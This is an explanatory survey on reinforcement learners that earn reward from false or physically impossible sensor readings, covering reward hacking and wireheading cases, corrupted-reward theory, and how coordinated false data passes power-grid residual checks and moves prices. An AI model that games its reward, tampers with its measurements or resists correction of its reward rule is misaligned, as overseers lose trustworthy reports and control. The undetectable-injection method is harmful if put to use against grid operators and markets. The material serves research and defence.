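# Reinforcement learners that profit from physically impossible sensor readings

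## What the agent is paid for and what is true

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have used it for board games, robots, power systems and energy markets. An agent in a power system observes only what meters, sensors and data feeds report. Its reward often comes from the same reports, so a wrong report can produce reward for something that never happened. The clearest cases are reports that no real state of the world could have produced.

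Suppose a solar panel covers 40 square metres and converts 20% of the sunlight falling on it into electricity. The sun delivers 500 watts per square metre, and the cells are at their reference temperature. The panel can produce at most 40 × 0.20 × 500 = 4,000 watts, or 4 kW, but its meter reads 6 kW. An agent that runs the local energy market earns one point for every kilowatt-hour it trades. Over the next hour it trades six, so at least two of its points are for energy the panel did not produce.

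The true state is what is physically the case, here a panel producing at most 4 kW. A reading is what an instrument reports about the true state, here 6 kW. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as how much of each panel's output to offer for sale. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also separates two rewards that people usually treat as one. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, which in this market comes from the meter and is six points. The true reward is the number the designer would give if they knew the true state, which is at most four points.

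Training pushes the policy towards whatever raised the observed reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink, loses some for breaking it, and gradually learns to put mugs away. The market agent learns the same way. It offers more from the faulty panel, collects more points, and offers more again next time. It doesn't need to understand cheating or know that the meter is wrong, because the true state is not part of the calculation.

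### Impossible readings and plausible false ones

A physically impossible reading is one that no true state could produce under known physical limits. The 6 kW report is an example. Now suppose that dirt has cut the panel's real output to 2 kW and the meter reports 3.9 kW. The error is almost as large, but a clean panel under the same sun could produce 3.9 kW. A check against physical limits would miss this error because it can only rule out impossible readings, not identify which possible state is the actual one. *SolarChain* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype market for city solar power, makes the same distinction: "Physical plausibility is not authenticity". Catching the error takes other evidence, such as the output of neighbouring panels or a second meter.

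An impossible reading shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the fault, because a reading is only impossible given the other readings one has decided to trust. The panel with the reported output of 6 kW may be producing 4 kW or nothing at all. It may also be working perfectly while the light sensor is faulty, since it would produce exactly 6 kW under 750 watts of sunlight per square metre.

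It also means impossible according to a particular model. *SolarChain* computes a panel's limit as

P_max = A × η × G × [1 − β(T − T_ref)],

where A is the area, η the efficiency, G the sunlight per square metre, T the temperature and β the share of output lost per degree of warming. At the reference temperature the bracket equals 1 and drops out, which is why the example could ignore it. The 20% is itself a rating. NLR, a US national laboratory, defines a panel's nominal efficiency as its value at reference conditions, and Sandia National Laboratories give those conditions as 1,000 watts per square metre and 25 °C. A panel that loses 0.4% per degree would have a limit of about 4.3 kW with its cells at 5 °C, so a report of 4.2 kW is impossible on a mild day and fine on a cold one. Dim light matters as well. At 100 watts per square metre the formula above allows the example panel 0.8 kW, while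 Sandia's correction for low light predicts 0.64 kW. A report of 0.75 kW agrees with one model and conflicts with the other.

For this reason a physics check, which flags or rejects readings that conflict with a physical model, usually leaves a margin. The BSRN, an international network of stations that measure sunlight at the ground, recommends two sets of limits. With the sun directly overhead, its ceiling for "physically possible" sunlight is roughly 2,140 watts per square metre, and its ceiling for "extremely rare" sunlight is roughly 1,680. The possible range extends down to −4 watts per square metre, although negative sunlight does not exist, because the instruments read slightly below zero at night. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, uses the same two tiers and gives them different flags in its data. A reading between the two ceilings is suspicious, but the physical limit does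 not rule it out.

### Who caused the false reading, and does it set the reward?

Nearly all the cases in this field can be sorted by what caused the false reading (a fault, another party or the agent itself) and by whether the agent's reward is calculated from that reading.

Faulty readings can be accidental, as when a meter drifts or a programmer mixes up two units. Another party may also falsify readings on purpose, which engineers call false data injection. Ou and colleagues note in *SolarChain* that this can create supply and rewards out of nothing in a solar market. The market agent may then profit from a fraud in which it had no part.

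Sometimes the agent produces the false reading. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulated room where a cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, and the robot learns from that count. After 500 practice episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered nothing to the bin, so its true reward was zero. Osei tested only one room layout, so the result shows that a standard learner can find the trick, but not how often it would.

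Dharna and colleagues retell how researchers trained an agent in the dungeon game NetHack to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent had a 40% success rate, higher than any earlier method, but it had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating made every monster on the screen change shape at random, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The program that computed the reward checked for the Oracle's symbol, so it counted this as a success. An Oracle on the first level is as impossible as 6 kW from a 4 kW panel, and a check on the level number would have rejected it.

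It is sometimes hard to tell whether a fault or the agent caused a false reading. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. The short circuit is a fault, but it happens only when the robot gets wet. A workable rule is to attribute a false reading to a fault if it would have been false whatever the agent did. By this rule, a fault caused the broken solar meter's reading, but the robot caused its own false reading by standing in the shower.

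Whether a false reading hurts or helps the agent depends on how its reward is calculated. Suppose the market agent trusts a meter that reads 6 kilowatt-hours and sells that amount, but the buyers receive only 4. The agent earns six points if the market pays according to the meter, but if the market pays for the energy received, the agent earns four and may owe a penalty for the shortfall.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, analyse how false observations can make an agent lose reward. Their adversary changes only what the agent observes, so the next state and the reward still depend on the true state. In a toy world with three states, an adversary that makes each state look like a different one cuts the normally optimal policy's total reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random, ignoring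 its observations, still earns something. Ou, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *SolarChain-Eval*, simulate a market agent that can gain from false readings. Its reward counts all the energy it matches with demand, including invalid supply, which is reported energy that nobody generated or that a physics check rejects.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, came close to isolating the effect of the reward rule. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model graded itself in response to the same prompt, but an outside score determined the reward. On one-sentence summaries, self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not. Self-grades that set the reward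 were inflated on every task, while those that did not showed almost no inflation or fell below measured quality on arithmetic and on judging film reviews. The reward rule therefore matters, though more than half of the inflation on summaries occurred even when self-grades did not set the reward.

| Who caused the false reading | Reward follows the reading | Reward follows the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
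| A fault | Agent gains: six points for a panel that yields 4 kW | Agent loses: a car with a GPS error hits a wall, an example from Zhang and colleagues |
| Another party | Agent can gain: invalid supply in the market of Ou and colleagues | Agent loses: the adversary of Zhang and colleagues |
| The agent itself | Agent gains: the rug in Osei's room | Nothing to gain directly: the unpaid self-grades of Africa and Ting |

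The same sensor reading often both informs the policy and sets the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this overlap restrains an agent somewhat, because an agent that corrupts its own observations loses information it needs to earn further reward. This restraint disappears when a separate instrument sets the reward. For example, if a market agent plans from weather forecasts and is rewarded according to a billing meter, corrupting the meter does not impair its planning.

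### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking means earning a high observed reward without achieving the outcome the designer wanted. It does not require a false reading. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race, according to the account that Dharna and colleagues quote. The score counter worked correctly, but the designers had rewarded hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

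Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement of its own reward. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which researchers implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats kept pressing the button that delivered the current and, according to Everitt and colleagues (2019), forgot to eat and sleep.

Wireheading is therefore only one kind of reward hacking. If the market agent trades 6 kilowatt-hours because the meter happens to read 6, it is overpaid but is not reward hacking. If training has taught it to favour panels with faulty meters because they pay better, that is reward hacking. It would be wireheading only if the agent tampered with the meter.

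Africa and Ting make the same distinction and argue that the boat race needs a better description of what the designer wants, while wireheading needs a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. A better formula would not help much with wireheading, because its input would still be the corrupted measurement.

Papers define reward hacking differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the term to cover both gaming a badly specified reward and tampering with the process that computes it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses it only for exploiting badly specified objectives, and calls direct manipulation of the reward channel wireheading or reward tampering. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues divided tampering into altering the program that computes the reward and feeding that program false information.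 Their example of the latter is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. False meter readings are the same kind of problem, because the program is intact but its input is wrong.

Some cases are hard to classify. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand earned reward when a person watching through one camera judged that it had grasped an object. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from that angle even though the hand held nothing. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, in contrast to wireheading. But the hand changed what the judge saw without changing what was true, much like Osei's rug, so it seems fairer to count both as interference with the measurement.

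In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied reward hacking and wireheading in one experiment. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it earned extra reward for relieving three artificial needs, including a need to pick things up. It could exploit that extra reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, which is reward hacking with an accurate measurement. In some runs it also had a button that reset the needs to zero, and pressing it is wireheading. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it.

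The agents failed to learn the task, and their behaviour stayed close to random, even though the reward gave them no reason to abandon it. The policy with the highest reward presses the button once or twice in an episode and still reaches the goal. Metoyer proved that the extra reward can never total more than 0.75 in an episode, and on each of 200 sampled layouts at least one route to the goal earned more than that in total. A measurement that the agent can corrupt may therefore ruin training even where giving up on the task is not what earns the most reward.

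### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can prove that a learner with access only to observed rewards must fail under stated assumptions, but it can't show that real meters satisfy those assumptions. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true state and can compute both the observed reward and the true one. The drawback is that the experimenter also wrote the false readings. Ou and colleagues acknowledge this about *SolarChain*, where the attacks are scripted and no data come from real inverters or smart meters.

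Attack studies test whether someone with a given kind of access can get false data past a check or make a trained controller act badly. When the reward still follows the true outcome, as it does for Zhang and colleagues, these studies are evidence of harm to the agent but not evidence about profit. Cases from real markets can document that a payment rule paid money for false readings, but unless a learning agent did the trading, they don't show whether one would have found the opportunity. Tests of physics checks measure a catch rate that holds only for the mix of false readings in the test. For example, a check could catch every report above the example panel's 4 kW and miss every false one below it.

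## The theory of learning from a corrupted reward

An agent that receives only meter readings can't, in general, learn to avoid a broken meter, as Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Most of the theory since then concerns what extra information, or what restriction on the agent, would make such learning possible.

### A decision process with two rewards

The standard mathematical model of RL is the Markov decision process. The agent is in some state and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. Everitt and colleagues added a part for faulty measurement. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process consists of:

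- S, a finite set of states
- A, a finite set of actions
- R, a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- Ṙ(s), the true reward of state s
- C_s(r), the corruption function, which gives the reward the agent observes in state s when the true reward is r

The observed reward is therefore R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). Where the sensor works, C_s returns r unchanged. The house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s returns 1 there whatever r is. The agent knows which state it is in, but not T, Ṙ or C.

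Regret measures how badly the agent fails. It is the true reward that the best policy for the agent's world would have collected over t steps, minus the true reward that the agent's policy collects. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over a class M of worlds that the agent might be in.

Suppose the market agent sells from one of four panels each hour and can switch freely between them, giving four states. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible hour is worth 1. The observed rewards below fit all three worlds.

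| Panel | Observed reward | True reward in World 1 | True reward in World 2 | True reward in World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

### Why observed reward is not enough

The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that M contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

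Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max_π̌ Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t),

where π̌ ranges over all policies. In other words, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. With four panels, the worst policy can lose a full point every hour by staying on a panel worth 0 while another is worth 1. Every policy therefore loses at least half a point an hour in some world.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, as World 1 is paired with World 2. The mirror world has true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and corruption function C_s(1 − r), so the two reversals cancel and the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. Because the agent can't tell the worlds apart, it acts the same way in both, and its true reward for any hour in one is 1 minus its true reward for that hour in the other.

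An agent that always sells from D earns nothing in World 1, where C would have paid 0.75. An agent that always sells from C earns 0.25 in World 2, where D would have paid 1. Each agent therefore loses 0.75 an hour in one of the two worlds. An agent that splits its time equally between C and D loses 0.375 an hour in each world, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss across the two. The general proof applies the same argument to the pair of worlds in which an agent can lose the most.

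The two worlds always produce the same data, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The result is useful because it forces designers to state what they are assuming about their instruments.

Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is limited. The designers have made some states safe, meaning free of corruption, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and where high rewards are common. Specifically, for any threshold δ, at most a share δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ.

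This is still not enough, because for any q of at least 2 there is a class of such worlds in which two idealised agents both have a long-run regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. One agent maximises expected observed reward. The other allows for wrong meters by treating the observed reward as evidence, and maximises expected true reward.

In World 3, only two meters are wrong, but the first agent settles on D, and so does the second if it considers working meters more likely than broken ones. Both get 0.25 an hour when A would have yielded 1, a loss of 0.75, or 1 − 1/4. If the second agent's beliefs had favoured another panel, that panel would have been the bad choice in some other world. Knowing that some meters are broken doesn't help much without a way to find out which.

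### Evidence from other states

In ordinary RL the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If a broken meter reports a high reward there, the agent has no other source to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s may receive a report about the reward of a different state s′. They assume that corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it receives a report, not on the state the report is about.

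Suppose again that at most q states are corrupt. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. The average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero. The proof uses a majority vote. Among more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong, and the correct ones all agree. Three reports about each state are therefore enough if one state is corrupt, and five are enough if two are. Ordinary RL provides only one report per state, so a single corrupt state breaks the condition unless the rewards can also be observed from a safe state.

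According to Everitt and colleagues, a supervisor who evaluates situations while the agent is back in a checked laboratory would supply reports that meet this condition. Watching a human expert often would not meet it, because the expert's actions mostly carry information about states a few steps away. In the solar market, an inspector's measurement or the output of neighbouring panels could provide evidence about panel D that does not pass through D's meter.

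The vote works only if the reports do not share an error, a condition that is hard to meet when all the sensors measure the same place. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) models a landowner who earns carbon credits according to several machine-learning estimates of the carbon in the soil. The landowner can physically alter the site before the measurement, and one alteration affects every estimate, so the estimates could all be wrong together and a vote among them would be useless. In the model, however, estimates can differ in their sensitivity to the alteration. When they do, they move by different amounts, and the pattern of disagreement contains information that a simple vote would discard.

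### Choosing at random among good states

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent with only the observed reward to go on can limit the damage from corruption by not seeking the maximum, an approach known as quantilisation. Their agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there.

The guarantee needs the easy world described above and at most q corrupt states out of |S|. With the threshold δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), the long-run regret per step is at most

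1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

Suppose there are 1,000 panels and one has a corrupt meter. The threshold is about 0.968, and at least about 32 panels have readings above it. The chance of picking the corrupt one is therefore at most about 3%, and any other choice yields at least 0.968. The expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so the regret is at most about 0.06. The two idealised agents of the previous theorem can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

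The bound weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows. It is 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are. For the four panels of World 3, two of which are corrupt, it is 0.91, which guarantees very little.

Randomness helps because a maximiser seeks the highest reading, which is likely to come from a meter that reads too high. If faults were unrelated to what the agent prefers, choosing at random would not help. The kind of randomness also matters. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action to explore, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, random actions will usually lead there too.

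In most real tasks an agent can't stay in one good state, so Everitt and colleagues give a general version that chooses among policies that get their reward from different sets of states. Its bound is 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|), where S^δ is the union of those sets. If the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states, only a δ close to 0 is achievable, which makes the bound weak. They consider this version impractical because of the data and computation it would need.

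For solar panels I­ would be wary of a different assumption, were this a design document: that corrupt states are few.

A software error shared by every panel of one make would corrupt hundreds of states at once. An agent choosing at random among the highest readings would then mostly pick faulty panels.

### When the agent can change the reading

In the 2017 model, corruption is a fixed property of certain states, and the agent encounters it only by entering them. Africa and Ting analyse the case where an action itself alters the observation that sets the reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some manipulating action is available in every state and always brings an observed reward of 1, and that honest actions bring at most r_task on average, which is less than 1. They prove that manipulating is then strictly better in every state, by at least 1 − r_task, however heavily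 the agent discounts the future. This follows because manipulating earns the maximum reward now and at every later step. The conditions are demanding, since few real agents can tamper with a meter from anywhere, without delay and with certain success.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues asked which designs would remove the incentive to tamper. They drew a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's actions to whatever those actions affect, and on to the reward. The agent can gain from influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward, and even then it may not. A billing meter that the agent can reach lies on such a path, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with it.

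Some of their designs protect the program that computes the reward. In one, the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward program. A market agent considering a more generous payment rule would judge the outcome by the old rule and see no gain. Such an agent may still have an incentive to stop its designers from correcting a bad rule, unless it plans as though the rule will never change. In another design, the agent treats human feedback as evidence about a fixed goal that it cannot influence. Neither design solves the problem of a false meter reading.

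Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies for false inputs, one of which is to compute the reward from the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function of this kind can reward the agent only for following that policy. But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

The more practical remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the true state. The market agent would earn points for the output it believes a panel produced, given the weather, the neighbouring panels and the meter's history. Tampering with the meter would then make the agent's beliefs less accurate but no more favourable, provided its model of the world accounts for the tampering. The analysis also rules out an incentive to corrupt that model, but it has to assume that the reward function is fixed,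 that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the agent plans as though its model will stay the same.

The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task. The last condition fails when a panel's broken meter is the only evidence of its output.

### Settling on the wrong policy

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, show why a learning algorithm that converges is poor evidence that its readings were right, though engineers often take convergence as a good sign. They study Q-learning when another party falsifies the costs. Q-learning is a common algorithm that estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state and adjusts its estimates after every step.

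They prove that Q-learning still converges if the falsified costs are bounded and always the same for the same state and action. The error in the estimates is at most the size of the falsification divided by 1 − β, where β is the discount factor, the weight on costs one step later. With β = 0.9, the error in the estimates can therefore be up to ten times the error in the costs. Falsifications below a certain size can't lead the agent to a given wrong policy, but larger ones can, and the agent then converges to that policy as smoothly as it would to the right one. These conditions don't require an attacker, since a meter that always reads too high by the same amount also meets them.

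Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that corrupting a small fraction of the rewards can make ordinary Q-learning's estimates arbitrarily wrong. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) present an algorithm to address this when each reward has the same probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by an arbitrary number. The algorithm stores the rewards received for each state and action, averages them after trimming the extremes, and discards any average outside a plausible range.

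After T steps, the algorithm's error is of order 1/√T, as for ordinary Q-learning with clean data, plus an extra term of order √ε. Provably, no algorithm can avoid this extra term when rewards are noisy. If the uncorrupted rewards have no noise, taking the median removes it.

All this assumes that most readings for each state and action are correct. If panel D's meter reads 1 every hour, all its readings are wrong and their median is 1. The method works for a data link that sometimes garbles a number, but not for a badly calibrated meter.

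### What a known physical limit changes

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that any reward function could be the true one. A physical limit learned from a source other than the reward rules some out. Suppose a trustworthy sunlight sensor shows that panel D can earn at most 0.5. D's reading of 1 is then impossible, which rules out World 2, where D really earns 1. Panel C earns 0.75 in both remaining worlds, so choosing C gives up no reward in World 1 and only 0.25 in World 3.

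Plausible errors remain, though, because a fourth world in which C earns nothing would fit every observation. The agent still needs a bound on the number of faults or a second source of evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, since the agent can then compute the correct reward. A meter known to read 50% too high would meet that condition, but a ceiling gives much less information.

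A ceiling can still make errors smaller. If the market pays for no more than the physical limit, it cannot overpay by more than that limit, and Huang and Zhu's bound then restricts how far a consistent fault can distort the agent's estimates.

The sunlight sensor also has to be right, because one that reads too high raises the ceiling and lets an impossible meter reading through. In the 2017 model the agent always knows its state, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the information about its state is corrupt too. This is a serious gap for power systems, where the state consists largely of sensor readings.

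Even a capped reward is only an approximation of the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose cleaning each of three rooms is equally valuable. Rewarding a robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is, because that reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

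They prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions avoid this problem only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. If a physics check leaves any relevant error in the reward, the reward is therefore unlikely to be safe to optimise without limit. However, the theorem proves only that the two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one.

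The same problem affects models of how the world behaves, including the approximate physics an agent might use for planning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On sufficiently large sets of policies, this is true of every approximate model except those that rank all policies correctly or treat them all as equal. When an agent is restricted to a short list of policies, a safe approximate reward generally exists, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that a safe approximate model may not. It also derives a planning horizon within which any such reversal stays small.

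Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion from economic assumptions. If quality has several dimensions and the evaluation covers only some, an optimised agent puts too little effort into the rest, whatever the training method. In a solar market, a check on maximum output would therefore not reward accuracy below the maximum.

*Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more encouraging about checks. It concerns agents that trade in a learned model of a market, where flaws in the model can create profits that would not exist in reality. Its theorem states that if an agent beats a nearly optimal strategy that respects the market's consistency laws by more than a small margin, the agent must violate at least one of those laws more than the strategy does. Unusual profit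 would then come with a detectable violation, much as an overpaid panel might exceed its physical limit. But the theorem assumes that false profits are linked to violations, which need not be true of solar meters, as the dirty panel with the plausible reading shows.

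## How false data can pass a power grid's consistency test

Grid operators can check each reading against a physical limit, such as a solar panel's maximum output. They can also check readings against each other, because power that flows into one part of a network has to come out somewhere else. This second check exposes many faulty meters that the first would miss, but a short proof shows why it can't expose errors that are consistent with each other.

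### More measurements than unknowns

A transmission grid consists of junctions, called buses, and the lines between them. The operator needs to know the flow on every line to prevent overloads. In the simplified model that most of this research uses, the phase angle at each bus is enough to work out all the flows. The phase angle measures how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

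Grids have many more meters than unknown angles. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a standard test network with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. The network has only 299 unknown angles, since the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition. A suitable set of 299 readings would therefore determine the whole state. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2016) explain in *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems* that the operator uses the spare readings to deal with random measurement noise. The spare readings also let the operator notice a faulty meter.

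State estimation computes the most likely state from all the readings together. The linear model is

z = Hx + e,

where z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknowns and e lists the measurement errors. H is a table with m rows and n columns that converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would show. Its entries depend on how the lines connect the buses and on the electrical properties of each line.

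The least-squares estimate x̂ is the state whose predicted readings, Hx̂, come closest to the actual ones. "Closest" means having the smallest sum of squared differences, with more weight on the more precise meters. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W contains the weights. The residual is what the estimate fails to explain, r = z − Hx̂. Its length ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the operator's software raises an alarm if ‖r‖ exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the operator decides how often accurate meters may cause a false alarm. If the noise is normally distributed and each meter's error has a variance of 1, then ‖r‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold for any chosen rate.

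### Three meters at one junction

Suppose lines A and B carry power into a junction and line C carries it out. The junction can't store power, so the flow on C must equal the sum of the other two. Each line has a meter, but only the flows on A and B are treated as unknowns. The rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The true flows are 60, 40 and 100 megawatts (MW), and each meter's random error has a standard deviation of 1 MW. The meter on line A then breaks and reads 72. According to the meters, 112 MW now flows in and 100 MW flows out. Least squares divides the mismatch of 12 equally among the three meters:

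| Line | True flow (MW) | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 104 | −4 |

The residual's length is √48, or about 6.9. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 2.6, so the software raises an alarm. Smaller faults can go undetected. If the meter on line A read only 4 MW too high, the residual's length would be about 2.3 without noise, which is below the threshold.

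The alarm does not show which meter is broken, because all three residuals have the same size and the pattern would be identical if B read 12 too high or C read 12 too low. A second meter on line A, correctly reading 60, would make the broken one identifiable. The residuals would then be 7.2 for the broken meter, −4.8 for the new one, and 2.4 and −2.4 for B and C. Operators usually compare residuals after dividing each by its normal spread, and the broken meter's would still be the largest. With the broken meter removed, the remaining readings fit exactly.

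This procedure suits faults that occur independently. As Liu and colleagues recount, engineers knew that several related errors could give an accurate meter the largest residual, and they developed more elaborate ways to find the bad readings. All of these methods still relied on ‖r‖ to detect that there were any bad readings.

### Errors that agree with each other

Now suppose a technician calibrated all three meters against the same faulty reference, so each reads 20% too high. They report 72, 48 and 120 MW. Since 72 + 48 = 120, the readings satisfy the junction equation, so the residual is zero. A second meter on line A would not help if it were calibrated against the same reference. The software will therefore miss a 20 MW error on line C, although it caught a 12 MW error on line A alone.

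Liu and colleagues proved the general result, which they first presented at a conference in 2009. If the readings z pass the test, the readings z + Hc also pass, for any list of numbers c. The proof has three steps:

- The least-squares formula turns the added error Hc into exactly c, so the estimated state becomes x̂ + c.
- The readings predicted from this new estimate are H(x̂ + c), or Hx̂ + Hc.
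- The new residual is therefore z + Hc − Hx̂ − Hc, which equals z − Hx̂, the old residual.

In the calibration example, c is (12, 8), the error in the two flows, and Hc is (12, 8, 20), the error in the three readings. The estimated flows shift by c, which accounts for all of the error in the readings. The residual is therefore the same as it would be with accurate meters, so lowering the threshold would not help.

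Any other error splits into a part of the form Hc and a remainder, and only the remainder changes the residual. With three meters and two unknowns, errors can vary in three independent directions, two of which the test cannot detect. Adding a meter adds a detectable direction but still leaves one undetectable direction for each unknown. The extra meter can make undetectable errors less likely, because it may also have to be wrong by exactly the right amount. Independent faults rarely match this closely, so the test remains useful against ordinary breakdowns.

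To cause such an error deliberately, an attacker would need to know H and be able to change all the affected readings together. Liu and colleagues assume both. A shared fault can cause the error without anyone knowing H, but it has to affect the meters in matching proportions.

### How readings become prices

Many wholesale electricity markets set a separate price at each bus, the locational marginal price, which is the cost of supplying one more unit of power there. The day-ahead market calculates prices from offers and demand forecasts. The real-time market, as Jia, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Data Quality on Real-Time Locational Marginal Price*, describe it, uses the estimated state. The operator's software estimates the flows, lists the lines that appear to be at their limits, and finds the cheapest small adjustment to generation that does not overload those lines. The price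 at bus i is

λᵢ = η − Σₖ Aₖᵢμₖ,

where η is a price common to the whole network, μₖ is the cost of congestion on line k, and Aₖᵢ is the change in flow on line k when one more unit of power enters at bus i. The sum covers only the lines that appear congested.

Suppose a generator in the west offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour and one in the east at $50, and the line between them can carry up to 100 MW. While the estimated flow is below 100 MW, the western generator can meet additional demand in the east, so the price is $20 everywhere. Once the estimate reaches 100 MW, any extra power for the east has to come from the eastern generator, and the price there jumps to $50. An error of 1 MW can cause this jump if the true flow is 99 MW, while an error of 30 MW has no effect on the price if the true flow is 60 MW.

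Jia and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. In their model, the possible states of a grid divide into regions with flat boundaries, and prices are constant within each region. An error in the meter readings changes prices only if it moves the estimate into a different region. Errors in the reported positions of switches can do more damage because they change the map of the network, which changes the regions and their prices. The model simplifies the market. Among other things, it omits the five-minute-ahead forecast that some operators run before deciding which lines are congested.

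Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) connected the two results by showing that someone who knows the layout of the transmission system could get false readings past the operator's test and consistently profit from the resulting prices. The profit comes from virtual bidding, in which a trader takes a position in the day-ahead market and reverses it in the real-time market, earning or losing the difference in price without producing or consuming any power. Xie and colleagues illustrated the finding on a test network with 14 buses.

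Their result depends on the theorem's assumptions about knowledge and access, and on real-time prices following the estimated congestion. According to Deng and colleagues, the analysis makes the profit likely but not certain, since random noise also affects the estimated flows. Choi (2014), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Data Integrity/Quality*, found that false data could also be profitable without triggering the test in a market that schedules generators over several future intervals at once.

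### Consequences for an agent that learns

Suppose an agent decides how much power to send through the three-meter junction, and its reward is the estimated flow on line C. With the badly calibrated meters, it earns 120 points for delivering 100 MW. Subtracting a penalty for large residuals would not prevent this, because the residual here is zero.

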